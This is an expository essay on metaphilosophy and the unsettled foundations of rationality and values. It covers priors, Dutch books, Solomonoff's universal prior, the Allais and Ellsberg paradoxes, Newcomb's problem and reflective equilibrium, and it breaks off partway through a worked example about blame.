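# Metaphilosophy and the Unsettled Foundations of Rationality and Values

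## What it means for the foundations of rationality and values to be open

Philosophy is the study, mostly by argument, of very general questions about what exists, what people can know and how they ought to live. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how people do it, and whether its methods lead to truth. The foundational questions about rationality and values are what a reasoner ought to believe on given evidence, how it ought to choose, and what it ought to want. These questions bear on every belief and every choice. Philosophers have not settled them and do not agree on how to settle them.

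Lewin (2026), in *Dissent and Unity in Metaphilosophy*, traces the word "metaphilosophy" to Karl Leonhard Reinhold in 1803 and the research field to the 1960s. Scholars in the field largely agree about its subject matter but disagree about much of the rest. Lewin argues that this disagreement is unavoidable, because any view of what philosophy is grows out of philosophical commitments that its holder already had. Albert Camus, preoccupied with absurdity, thought that philosophy had only one serious problem, suicide. Rudolf Carnap, a logician who studied the language of science, declared philosophy to be the theory of science, but decades later he admitted that none of his definitions had fully satisfied him and gave up the search. Lewin's six examples of this kind make it plausible that such bias is common, but they don't establish his stronger claim that a neutral metaphilosophy is impossible.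 Still, the worry is real, because anyone checking the methods of philosophy has to use some of them to do it.

### The questions themselves

Suppose a gambler sees a strange coin land heads three times, and is then offered a bet that costs £6 and returns £10 if the next toss is heads. Whether she should accept depends first on her prior, the probabilities she gave to the coin's possible biases before she saw any toss. Say she considered every bias, from always tails to always heads, equally likely. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning, she multiplies the prior probability of each bias by the probability of getting three heads with that bias, then rescales the results so that they total 1. She now puts the chance of a fourth head at 4/5, so the bet is worth 0.8 × £10 − £6 = £2 to her on average. A second gambler started out 99% sure that the coin was fair and gave the remaining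 1% to its having two heads. The same rule puts his chance of a fourth head at about 54%, so he would expect to lose about 63p on average.

The two gamblers have seen the same three tosses, and they use the same rule for learning and the same rule for choosing, which is to take whatever pays more on average. Yet one bets and the other declines, because they started with different priors, and the tosses don't show which prior was right. The rules for learning and choosing matter just as much. A gambler who equates the chance of heads with its frequency so far is now certain of heads, and one who cares only about avoiding the worst outcome declines the bet as long as tails is possible. So there are three foundational questions about rationality: which prior to start with, which rule to use for learning and which rule to use for choosing.

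One question about values is what is ultimately worth wanting: pleasure, getting what one wants, or things such as knowledge and friendship that may be good for a person whether or not she wants them. Another is what would make any answer to that question correct. This belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether any of them are true independently of what people think.

### Four senses of "open"

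An open question is one with no answer that most competent judges accept. That can come about in four quite different ways.

- Nobody has the answer, but people agree on how to get it. Whether a new drug lowers blood pressure more than the old one is open until somebody runs the trial.
- Nobody has the answer, and people do not agree on what would count as finding it. Are flies conscious? Biologists can map every cell in a fly's brain and still disagree about which feature of the map would show that the fly feels anything.
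- There is no fact to find. How many grains of sand make a heap? On the usual view the word "heap" just isn't that precise.
- There is an answer for each reasoner, and the answers differ. Coriander is pleasant to eat for some people and tastes of soap to others.

Each case calls for a different next step. The drug needs a trial, while the question about flies needs someone to work out what would count as evidence. There is no point in looking for the exact number of grains, and anyone who needs a number should pick one, as a tax office does when it defines a small business. Nobody should settle the question about coriander by a vote.

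Philosophers also disagree about the sense in which the foundational questions are open. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written at length on decision theory and metaphilosophy, thinks a method is missing. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that people seem to need "some kind of breakthrough in metaphilosophy" about the right way to reflect on values, one so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it. Someone who believes there are no facts about values will doubt there is anything for such a breakthrough to uncover.

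### Metaethical positions, and their counterparts about rationality

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. Naturalist realists think moral facts are part of the natural world, perhaps facts about what makes creatures flourish, so ordinary investigation can provide evidence about them. Non-naturalists think moral facts are a distinct kind of fact that no experiment would reveal. Critics therefore press them to explain how anyone comes to know such facts.

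Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes. Error theorists think that moral claims try to state such facts and fail, so "cruelty is wrong" is false in roughly the way that claims about witches are false. Expressivists think that moral claims express attitudes rather than state facts, so a person who calls cruelty wrong is expressing her disapproval of it. Constructivists accept moral truths but hold that some procedure makes them true, such as agreement under fair conditions, and philosophers dispute whether this view is anti-realist. Relativists think that a moral claim is true or false only relative to a person or a culture. *Some Unattractive Meta-Ethical Positions, Free to a Good Home* (2018) collects other positions that are not obviously self-contradictory but are passed over in the literature.

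Each of these views applies to the two gamblers. A realist about rationality thinks at least one of them started from the wrong prior, even if no argument could change that gambler's mind. An error theorist thinks there is no right prior, so neither gambler made the mistake of starting from a wrong one. An expressivist thinks that calling a prior unreasonable expresses the speaker's refusal to reason from it. A constructivist looks for the prior that follows from the rules any agent must accept in order to reason at all, and a relativist lets each gambler keep his or her own prior.

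Dai treats rationality and values together in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*. His first possibility is that there are facts about what everyone should want, just as there are facts about which prior and which decision theory are right, and that most advanced beings discover these facts and live by them. The second is that most beings can discover such facts but are only partly motivated by them. The third is that there are no facts about what to value, only facts about how to turn a mix of emotions, drives and circular preferences into consistent preferences. Dai finds this plausible because it would be strange to have facts about what is rational and none about how to become rational. The fourth lacks even those facts, but each person's reflection reaches a stable result that she can call her real values. In the fifth, reflection doesn't stabilize, and where she ends up may depend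 on whether she had coffee first or on the order in which she met the arguments. The sixth is the only one in which there are no facts about rationality either.

Dai suggests that the sixth alternative could be true if, for example, no decision theory does better than every other in every situation and there is no widely agreed way to say which is best overall. The first claim is easy to defend. One comment on *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* quotes a paper by Joar Skalse that gives a general recipe for building a problem case against any decision theory. Another comment describes a very simple case, in which a powerful being destroys whoever uses the theory in question. The second claim is harder to defend, because one can still rank the theories by weighting the possible worlds, which is the only way out that the second commenter sees. These weights are very nearly a prior, so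 the search for the right decision theory leads back to the search for the right prior. Someone who thinks there is a right prior can therefore accept the whole argument and still believe there is a best decision theory.

Another commenter objects that "should" means nothing until somebody specifies a goal. If so, claims about what everyone should value are empty, and we can only give advice about how to reach a given goal. That would eliminate much of metaethics, but the question about priors would remain, since both gamblers had the same goal.

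### What philosophers believe

The best evidence about where philosophers stand comes from *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023). In the autumn of 2020, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. The invitations went to regular faculty of philosophy departments with at least four members in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US, and to philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. For each question, respondents could accept an answer or lean toward it, endorse several answers, or give another response, such as that they were undecided.

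The three most relevant questions in Bourget and Chalmers's survey concern Newcomb's problem, moral realism, and normative ethics. In Newcomb's problem, people who judge an act by what it causes take two boxes, while people who judge it by what it is evidence for take one. Normative ethics is the study of what makes acts right. Consequentialists look to outcomes, deontologists to duties that can hold even when breaking them would do more good, and virtue ethicists to character. The number of people answering each question comes from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

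| Question | People answering | Accept or lean toward | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 1,071 | two boxes 39%, one box 31% | 30% |
| Metaethics | 1,719 | moral realism 62%, anti-realism 26% | 12% |
| Normative ethics | 1,741 | virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% | 18% |

The last row adds up to more than 100% because many people endorsed more than one theory. Virtue ethics alone received 25% of all answers, consequentialism alone 21%, and deontology alone 20%. On Newcomb's problem, 714 respondents skipped the question or did not know it well enough to answer, so the 39% who chose two boxes were 418 people.

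A clear majority of philosophers favor moral realism, but they disagree about what it amounts to. When 1,024 respondents were offered five more specific views, 32% chose naturalist realism, 27% non-naturalism, 21% constructivism, 11% expressivism and 5% error theory. There was more agreement on whether two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. PhilPapers reports that 70% said yes and 19% said no. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that rationality dictates a single prior and a single rule for learning, because two people who followed both would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. Philosophers also disagree about vagueness. About 24% lean toward the view that it is a matter of ignorance, which implies that there is an exact number of grains at which sand becomes a heap, and that nobody can know it.

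These figures describe the 23% who answered, among whom specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were over-represented by about half and women under-represented by about a quarter. When Bourget and Chalmers corrected for field and gender, few results moved by more than three percentage points. They could not correct for other differences between those who answered and those who didn't, and they acknowledge a strong bias toward analytic, English-language philosophy.

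### What the disagreement is evidence for

If Newcomb's problem has one right answer for everybody, then at least six in ten of the philosophers who gave an answer have not found it, whichever it is, so their training and methods do not reliably lead them to it. Views also changed little over time. Among people who took part in both the 2009 and 2020 surveys, support for one box went from 23.1% to 21.7% and for two boxes from 35.0% to 33.5%, and most shifts on other questions were small as well. Still, 88% of respondents in 2020 thought that philosophy makes at least a little progress.

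Lasting disagreement among philosophers doesn't show that there is no right answer. Geologists argued for decades about whether continents move, and the continents were in fact moving. We would expect lasting disagreement if philosophers lack a method for finding the answer, if there is no fact to find, or if the answer differs from one reasoner to another, so counting philosophers' views can't distinguish these possibilities. It also can't show that the larger camp is right. Bourget and Chalmers don't offer their results as a guide to the truth, because they consider it unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on it.

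A majority among specialists may not be enough to settle a philosophical question. Of the 48 decision theorists who answered, 73% take two boxes in Newcomb's problem and 21% take one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post that breaks the figures down by field. Trusting only specialists would nearly settle that question, but it would also nearly settle the existence of God, since 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists, against 17% of other philosophers. Believers may be more likely to enter that field, and something similar could be true of decision theory. The survey data do not show whether expertise shapes opinion or opinion shapes the choice of field. The forum post itself calls the specialists "astonishingly wrong".

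### Why a designer cannot wait

Philosophers can leave these questions undecided, but anyone who builds an agent, meaning a system that takes in information and picks actions, has to build in some answer to them. Suppose someone writes a program to bet on coin tosses. It needs some starting numbers, a way to change them after each toss and a way to pick a bet. If she has never heard of priors and sets every starting number equal because that is easiest to type, the program will bet as the first gambler did, acting on an answer to the question of priors that nobody chose.

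Questions about values seem easier to postpone. A comment on *Reminder Morality Is Unsolved* describes a person who knows that she is unsure of her values and is willing to reflect on them carefully. An AI system could perhaps serve her without first solving metaethics or metaphilosophy, by keeping her safe, gathering resources for her and letting her work out the rest. The commenter doubts that this would work for the many people who seem unwilling to question their moral beliefs at all. Even for the reflective person, the system has to settle a good deal on her behalf. It needs a prior and a decision rule to judge which risks are worth taking to gather resources, and some view of which influences on her thinking count as help and which as interference.

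## Axioms for rational belief and choice, and where they stop, 1926–1981

Between 1926 and 1954 a few mathematicians, economists and philosophers proved theorems that seem to supply much of what a betting program needs. They started from axioms about preference that look hard to deny, for example that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk should also prefer tea to milk. They then proved that anyone who obeys the axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number for how good it is, and an option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. These results are called representation theorems.

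### From preferences to numbers

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, sketched the first set of axioms in a 1926 essay, "Truth and Probability". He wanted to measure how strongly a person believes something from her choices. Suppose she prefers a holiday to a book, but doesn't mind whether she gets the holiday on heads and the book on tails or the other way round. Then she must believe in heads to degree 1/2. Ramsey could use such 50–50 gambles to measure value. If she is indifferent between getting the book for certain and a 50–50 gamble between the holiday and nothing, the book is worth half as much to her as the holiday. With a scale of value, he could then measure her other beliefs. Suppose the holiday is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0. If she is indifferent between a prize worth 0.7 and a holiday that she gets only if it rains, her degree of belief in rain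 is 0.7.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as in a lottery, and derived only the utilities, in a proof they published in 1947. In the usual modern statement, their agent can compare any two lotteries, her preferences never run in a circle, and no outcome is so good or so bad that tiny changes in probability stop mattering. The fourth axiom, independence, is the most disputed. It requires an agent who prefers A to B to also prefer a coin toss between A and C to one between B and C, because the two gambles differ only when A or B comes up.

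In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences among acts, where an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. Someone who would rather have $100 if it rains than $100 if her team wins thinks rain is more likely. Savage showed that preferences obeying his seven postulates fit exactly one set of probabilities, together with utilities that are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, like temperatures. Under the sure-thing principle, his counterpart to independence, if two acts have the same consequences whenever some event does not occur, the choice between them should depend only on their consequences when it does.

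Not all of these axioms are demands of reason. Savage's proof requires an agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states, including absurd ones. In *Subjective Expected Utility*, a review of the theories published up to 1980, Fishburn pays particular attention to the tension between realistic decisions and axioms included to make the mathematics easier. Even the requirement that an agent can compare any two options is open to doubt. A student torn between law and music may stay torn when the lawyer's salary rises by £100. If so, she wasn't exactly indifferent before, and it is hard to say what mistake she has made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists goods that cannot be ranked against each other as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory.

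The theorem shows only that a person who satisfies the axioms chooses as if he held certain probabilities, which may not be the ones he believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a person who is confused about bets on a coin. His preferences fit a 60% probability of heads, although past tosses have led him to believe it is 40%. He may still satisfy every axiom, and the theorem then yields the 60%. The theorem therefore supports having coherent preferences, but it doesn't show that anyone should choose by the probabilities her evidence supports.

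### Dutch books

Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti also gave a more direct argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Suppose Anna believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow, and to degree 0.6 that it won't. She considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and the same for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one pays $1, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If both her degrees of belief had been 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought the two tickets from her for 80 cents, and she would have owed him $1.

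A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability is exposed to one if she bets at the prices those beliefs imply. Later authors proved the converse, that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss to someone who is coherent, meaning that her degrees of belief obey those laws.

Ramsey mentioned the argument only in passing, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* this has caused much confusion about what he meant to show. One obvious objection is that nobody has to bet, so Anna could buy the first ticket and refuse the second. Defenders reply that the lost money is only a symptom of inconsistent valuation. Together the two tickets guarantee a dollar, yet Anna values that dollar at $1.20 when it is split between them. This is a good reply, but it assumes that a pair of bets is worth the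 sum of what each is worth alone, which people who reject expected utility often deny.

The argument also extends to learning, a step that *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) credits to the philosopher David Lewis. Suppose a gambler starts out thinking every bias of a coin equally likely, but plans to return to even odds if the first three tosses are heads, because tails will be "due". Before the first toss, her probability is 1/4 for three heads in a row and 1/5 for four, so her probability for a fourth head, given three, is 4/5. The bookmaker sells her two tickets. One costs 80 cents and pays $1 if the fourth toss is heads, with a full refund unless the first three are heads. The other costs 5 cents and pays 20 cents if the first three are heads. If the three heads don't come, she loses 5 cents. If they do, she collects 20 cents on the second ticket and sells the first back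 for 50 cents, which is all she now thinks it is worth, so she loses 15 cents. Planning to follow Bayes' rule is the only way to rule out such losses, although the argument doesn't count against a gambler who has no plan.

### What coherence leaves free

All this gives a designer a rule for learning and, if she accepts the axioms, a rule for choosing. It gives her almost no help with the prior. Rudolf Carnap, who hoped for a logic that would fix how far evidence supports a hypothesis, found a whole family of acceptable answers instead. In 1952 he published a family of rules for predicting from past cases. For a coin that has landed heads h times in n tosses, they put the chance of another head at

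(h + λ/2) / (n + λ)

where λ is a number that the reasoner picks. A large λ means that it takes a lot of evidence to move her.

A reasoner with λ = 2 has the same uniform prior as the gambler who accepted the £6 bet, and after three heads she too arrives at (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8. A second reasoner, with λ = 200, has a Beta(100,100) prior, which is concentrated around a fair coin. After the same three tosses, she arrives at 103/203, or about 0.507. Both are coherent, so no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against either.

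Bayesians often answer that evidence will bring the two together, and to some extent it does. After 1,000 heads in a row, the first reasoner puts the chance of another at 0.999 and the second at 0.917. But a third reasoner with a λ of two million would still be at about 0.500, and someone who starts out certain that the coin is fair can coherently stay at 1/2 forever. Convergence happens only among people who see the same evidence and did not exclude the truth at the start, and no number of tosses is enough for all of them. Long-run convergence also doesn't help someone who must decide after three tosses.

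Another idea is to treat all possibilities alike when there is no reason to favour any of them. But there is more than one way to count possibilities. Four coin tosses have sixteen possible sequences. If each sequence is equally likely, then after three heads the chance of a fourth is 1/2. We could instead count the total number of heads, which can be zero, one, two, three or four. If each of these five totals is equally likely, four heads has probability 1/5. Three heads followed by a tail is one of the four ways to get a total of three, so it has probability 1/20. The chance of a fourth head is then (1/5)/(1/5 + 1/20) = 0.8. Both calculations treat the possibilities alike, but their answers for the next toss differ as much as those from Carnap's rules.

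### Solomonoff's universal prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, proposed a single prior for every prediction problem. He replaced the hypotheses a person happens to think of with all the programs that a computer can run, and gave shorter programs more weight. Write the data as a string x of zeros and ones. In its modern form, the universal prior gives x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

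where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, leaving out programs that merely add unused bits to a shorter one. The length is in bits. One can picture it as feeding a computer random coin flips in place of a program and asking how likely it is to print x. To predict the next bit, one divides the probability of x followed by that bit by the probability of x. If only two programs fit the data so far, one 10 bits long and the other 15, the short one gets 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of the long one.

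This makes precise the old advice to prefer simple explanations. Solomonoff showed that if a random process generates the data, and a computer could calculate that process's probabilities, then the total expected squared error of his predictions is finite even over an infinite series. His predictions therefore come arbitrarily close to the true probabilities. But designers can only approximate M. No program can calculate it exactly, because the program would have to determine, for every other program, whether that program will ever print the data.

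Program length depends on the computer, which is the more serious difficulty for the problem of priors. A machine could be built so that the one-bit program "1" prints three heads and then only tails. To run any other program, the user types "0" first, and the machine then behaves like an ordinary one. It can still run every program, so it qualifies for Solomonoff's definition. Its one-bit program has weight 1/2, and all the others share the other half. If the ordinary machine gives three heads a probability of 1/4, then after three heads the one-bit program has weight 1/2 against 1/8 for all its rivals together. The probability of tails next is therefore at least 4/5, whereas the uniform prior gave heads a probability of 4/5.

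One more head would eliminate the one-bit program, and the two machines would agree from then on. In general, the probabilities from two machines can differ by at most a constant factor, which depends on how long a program one machine needs in order to imitate the other and not on the data. Defenders of the universal prior rely on this. But the factor can be as large as one likes, since somebody could build a machine whose favourite program goes wrong only after a million tosses. It is natural to reply that we should use a simple machine. That needs a measure of simplicity for machines, and the measure was supposed to come from the machine. Solomonoff greatly narrowed the problem, because his prior rules out no hypothesis that a computer could express, but the freedom that he tried to remove comes back with the choice of machine. (Wei Dai later argued that the universal prior is wrong for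 other reasons.)

### Allais, Ellsberg and the people who break the axioms

So far the complaint has been that the axioms leave too much open. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais argued that they also forbid reasonable choices. His example is easiest to follow in Savage's version, a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets. Before drawing one ticket, you choose between options A and B, and then separately between C and D.

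| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because a guaranteed $1 million is too good to risk. They also choose D over C, because a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. But A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and C and D also pay the same as each other on those tickets. On the first eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. By the sure-thing principle, anyone who chooses A over B should therefore choose C over D. No utilities for the three prizes can make both A better than B and D better than C.

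Savage himself made the choices the axiom forbids when he first met the problem. After arranging the tickets this way, he reversed his choice in the second pair and described the change as correcting an error. Others have seen the same arrangement and felt no need to change. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people written arguments on both sides and found that most of those who had violated the axiom continued to do so.

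The case for these people is that drawing ticket 1 after choosing B is worse than drawing it after choosing D. You get nothing either way, but by choosing B you gave up a certain million. A defender of the axioms can accept this and count "nothing, after giving up a certain million" as a separate and worse outcome, so that the choices obey the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly counts the risk itself among the outcomes of a risky act for anyone averse to risk. But if we can always redescribe the outcomes until the choices fit, the axioms no longer rule anything out. To keep them useful, we need to specify which differences between outcomes a rational person may care about, and none of the theorems does this.

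Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, attacked the assumption that people have definite probabilities. In his 1961 example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Offered a $100 prize, most people would rather bet on red than on black, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first implies that they think red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite, since both of those bets include yellow.

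People who choose this way know that the chance of red is 1/3, while the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. They also know that the chance of "black or yellow" is 2/3, while the chance of "red or yellow" could be as low as 1/3. Someone who always picks the bet with the better worst case makes the choices Ellsberg described. She might say that if she gave black a single probability, she would be claiming knowledge she doesn't have.

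Her caution can cost her money, though. Suppose she holds a ticket that pays on red or yellow, and she pays a dollar to swap it for one on black or yellow. Somebody then draws a ball and tells her only whether it is yellow. If it is, either ticket would have won, so she has wasted a dollar. If it isn't, her ticket now wins only on black, whose chance might be zero, while red still has a chance of at least 1/3. So she pays another dollar to swap back. She ends up with what her original ticket would have paid, minus one or two dollars. She can avoid this by thinking ahead and refusing the first swap, or by sticking to a plan she no longer likes. The two sides disagree about whether having to do that is a sign of irrationality or just an acceptable drawback of caution.

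The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* recounts a large body of experiments since the mid-1960s that has cast doubt on expected utility as a description of how people choose. That people break the axioms cannot alone refute them as a standard, any more than common mistakes in arithmetic refute arithmetic. The two examples are hard to dismiss because informed people stand by their choices after someone has explained the supposed mistake.

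### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem divides people who accept expected utility. The Californian physicist William Newcomb invented it, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick made it famous with a 1969 paper. A transparent box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or both boxes. Yesterday, a predictor who is right about such choices 99% of the time put the million in the closed box only if he predicted that you would take that box alone. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Nozick found that people divide almost evenly, while readers who wrote to the puzzle writer Martin Gardner after he described the problem in 1973 favored taking only the closed box by 5 to 2.

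Evidential decision theory judges an act by what it is evidence for. Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher, set it out in 1965, partly to repair a weakness in Savage's theory. Savage's agent weighs consequences by the probability of each state, and this goes wrong if her act affects the state. A student might reason that studying is a waste of effort if she is going to pass and equally a waste if she is going to fail, and conclude that she shouldn't bother. Jeffrey therefore used the probability of each state given the act. Studying makes a pass more likely, so the student should study. In Newcomb's problem his method gives:

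- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time for taking one box to have the higher expected payoff.

Causal decision theory judges an act by what it causes. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that a person facing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. In Newcomb's problem, nothing she does can change what is in the closed box. If q is her probability that it holds the million, taking it alone is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

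Savage's theorem cannot settle the matter, because his theory takes the list of states as given. If the states are "the box is full" and "the box is empty", and the agent gives each the same probability whatever she does, his formula favours two boxes. If the states are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the same formula favours one. Joyce (1999) reports a result of Gibbard's that lets causal theorists use Savage's axioms, but only if the agent is certain that the states do not depend on what she does. One-boxers have no reason to accept that restriction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey's theory and causal theory each have a representation theorem too, and Joyce later proved a general theorem that yields either theory, depending on how one interprets its probabilities.

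The strongest argument for taking one box is that one-boxers end up richer, which they put to two-boxers as the taunt "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" If a hundred people take one box and a hundred take both, the first group will average about $990,000 and the second about $11,000. The two-boxers could have foreseen this, and it is odd for a theory of how to get what you want to leave its followers so much poorer.

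In the best argument for taking both boxes, a friend who wants you to be rich can see into the closed box. Whatever the friend sees, they hope you take both, and it would be strange to go against advice you know any well-informed friend would give. In a more everyday case, a gene causes a disease and also makes people enjoy chess, which is itself harmless. Giving up chess would be good news about your genes, but it would not protect you. Lewis objected that the evidential theory recommends "managing the news" about things you can't control.

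Evidential theorists answer that the chess player may as well play. She can notice how much she wants to, and that craving is already evidence that she has the gene, so playing adds no further evidence. This answer works if people know their own desires well. But if the predictor in Newcomb's problem also relies on desires that the chooser can notice, the same reasoning leads evidential theorists to take both boxes. To keep taking one box, they have to suppose that the predictor knows something about them that they don't.

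Gibbard and Harper answered the taunt about riches by saying that if someone good at predicting behaviour "rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded." The two-boxer never had a chance at the million, because the box was already empty when she chose. Lewis was a committed two-boxer too, but in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, published in 1981, he asked whether one-boxers had to accept this reply. He imagined a predictor who announces that the million will go to people who choose irrationally by the evidential theory's own standard. If taking one box is irrational by that standard, then one-boxers get the million, so taking one box is excellent evidence of being rich, which makes it rational after all. Supposing that taking both is irrational leads to the same contradiction. If neither choice is irrational, the predictor never leaves the million, and then two boxes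 are better by $1,000, so taking one is irrational. Every case ends in contradiction, so there can be no such predictor. A one-boxer can't expect someone to reward the choice she considers irrational, so she has no reason to accept that rational people can end up poorer in this way. Lewis called the dispute a standoff.

The argument from riches can also count against evidential decision theory. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, the predictor puts in the million only for people who would leave the $1,000 behind even while looking at the million. Someone who sees a full box learns nothing more about it from her choice, so under evidential theory, as under causal theory, she should take both. A good predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty for people who follow either theory. The people who get rich follow neither, but they choose as updateless decision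 theory, developed later, recommends.

### What the two sides disagree about

Little of the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about facts. In *Riches and Rationality*, a one-boxer named Erica agrees with her two-boxing friend that she would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes, but still thinks she chose correctly. Two-boxers agree that one-boxers get richer on average. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist may even agree that it is rational to train yourself to be a one-boxer before the predictor looks at you, and still think it irrational to take one box when the time comes.

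They don't have to disagree about English either. "If I took both boxes, the closed one would be empty" sounds true if we let the past vary with the choice, as we do when we say "If she had got up at six, she would have gone to bed earlier." *Two-boxing is irrational* makes this point about ordinary speech, then accepts Gibbard and Harper's definition of their conditional and still argues for taking one box.

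The disputes about Allais's and Ellsberg's examples are similar. Anyone can check that the popular choices break the sure-thing principle. The parties disagree about whether a rational person must obey it, which more data on how people choose would not settle. Even if they mean different things by "rational", separating the meanings doesn't settle what to choose. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* Lewis calls the choice that is the best news V-rational and the choice with the best effects U-rational. With those terms, the two sides on Newcomb's problem no longer contradict each other, but a person in front of the boxes still has to take one or two, and knowing which choice each term describes doesn't settle which she should make.

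## How philosophers settle questions, and how far they succeed, 1951 to the present

When Savage found that his choice in Allais's lottery conflicted with his axiom, he changed his choice. Other people rejected the axiom instead. Both were using the method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They had found a conflict between a general principle and a judgment about a particular case, and they gave up whichever they were less sure of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and adds that philosophers use it much more often than they endorse it by name.

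### From Rawls's procedure to reflective equilibrium

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), the American political philosopher John Rawls asked whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding between people's conflicting interests. He thought the objectivity of ethics depends only on whether such a procedure exists, not on whether values exist as entities or on what causes people's moral judgments.

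Rawls begins by defining a competent judge as someone who has at least ordinary intelligence, knows the facts, looks for reasons on both sides, allows for her own biases and can imagine what other people's interests mean to them. He leaves the principles she accepts out of the definition because he wants to use her verdicts as evidence for principles, which would otherwise be circular. He then keeps only her considered judgments. For a judgment to qualify, she must have nothing to fear or gain from it, have heard all sides of a real dispute, feel certain, and not have reached it by consciously applying a moral theory. Other competent judges must also decide similar cases the same way.

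The next step is to look for a small set of principles that would lead anyone who applied them to the same verdicts, case by case. Rawls gives four tests for such principles. They should fit the considered judgments, and competent judges should come to accept them after open discussion. They should settle cases that had puzzled people, such as when punishment is just. Finally, when a principle conflicts with a judgment, people should sometimes give up the judgment. For example, people often blame a man for a trait he could not have got rid of by choice. When told that this breaks the rule against condemning people for such traits, many withdraw the blame and keep the rule.

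Rawls's filters exclude much of what philosophers argue about, which explains some of the agreement his procedure produces. They remove hypothetical cases and any judgment on which competent people divide, such as when a third decide one way, a third decide the opposite way and a third say they don't know. Philosophers divide in nearly those proportions on Newcomb's problem. Rawls thought we could test principles of evidence in much the same way as principles of justice, but if we applied his filters to principles of choice, nobody's judgment about Newcomb's problem would count.

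Nelson Goodman, another American philosopher, described a similar procedure for logic in 1955. Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium* credits him with introducing the method, though not the name. Goodman held that an inference is justified if it follows valid rules, and that the rules are justified if they agree with the inferences we accept. He admitted that this is circular but thought the circle harmless, because we can correct the rules and inferences against each other.

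Goodman's best-known example concerns the rule that we should expect past patterns to continue. Every emerald examined so far is green. A thing is "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the rule also tells us to expect emeralds first examined from 2100 onward to be blue. Nobody accepts that inference, so we have to amend the rule. Goodman amended it by preferring words like "green", which people have used successfully in many past predictions.

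Rawls named the method "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and made the two-way adjustment between principles and judgments central. He also dropped the idea that the aim is to reproduce the judgments people start with. On his account, someone who reflects properly should consider every principle she might plausibly accept, along with the arguments for each, and she may end up with a very different sense of justice. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever finish considering them all.

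### Two drivers

Suppose two drivers each look at their phones for five seconds. One gets home safely. The other hits and kills a child who runs out in front of the car. Ines is sure that the second driver deserves far more blame than the first. She is also sure that a driver who hits a child because he has a stroke without warning deserves none.

Her first principle is that people deserve blame in proportion to the harm they cause. It fits her judgments about the two drivers, but it implies that the man who had the stroke deserves blame. She is surer that he is blameless than she is of the principle, so she limits it to harm that people cause through malice or carelessness.

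A friend then asks about a woman who poisons her husband's tea, but the cat knocks it over before he drinks any. She has caused no harm, so under the new principle she deserves no blame. Ines can't accept that. She changes the principle again, so that blame depends on what people intend and what risks they take, whatever happens afterwards. This fits the poisoner and the man who had the stroke. But the two drivers took the same risk, so now they deserve the same blame.

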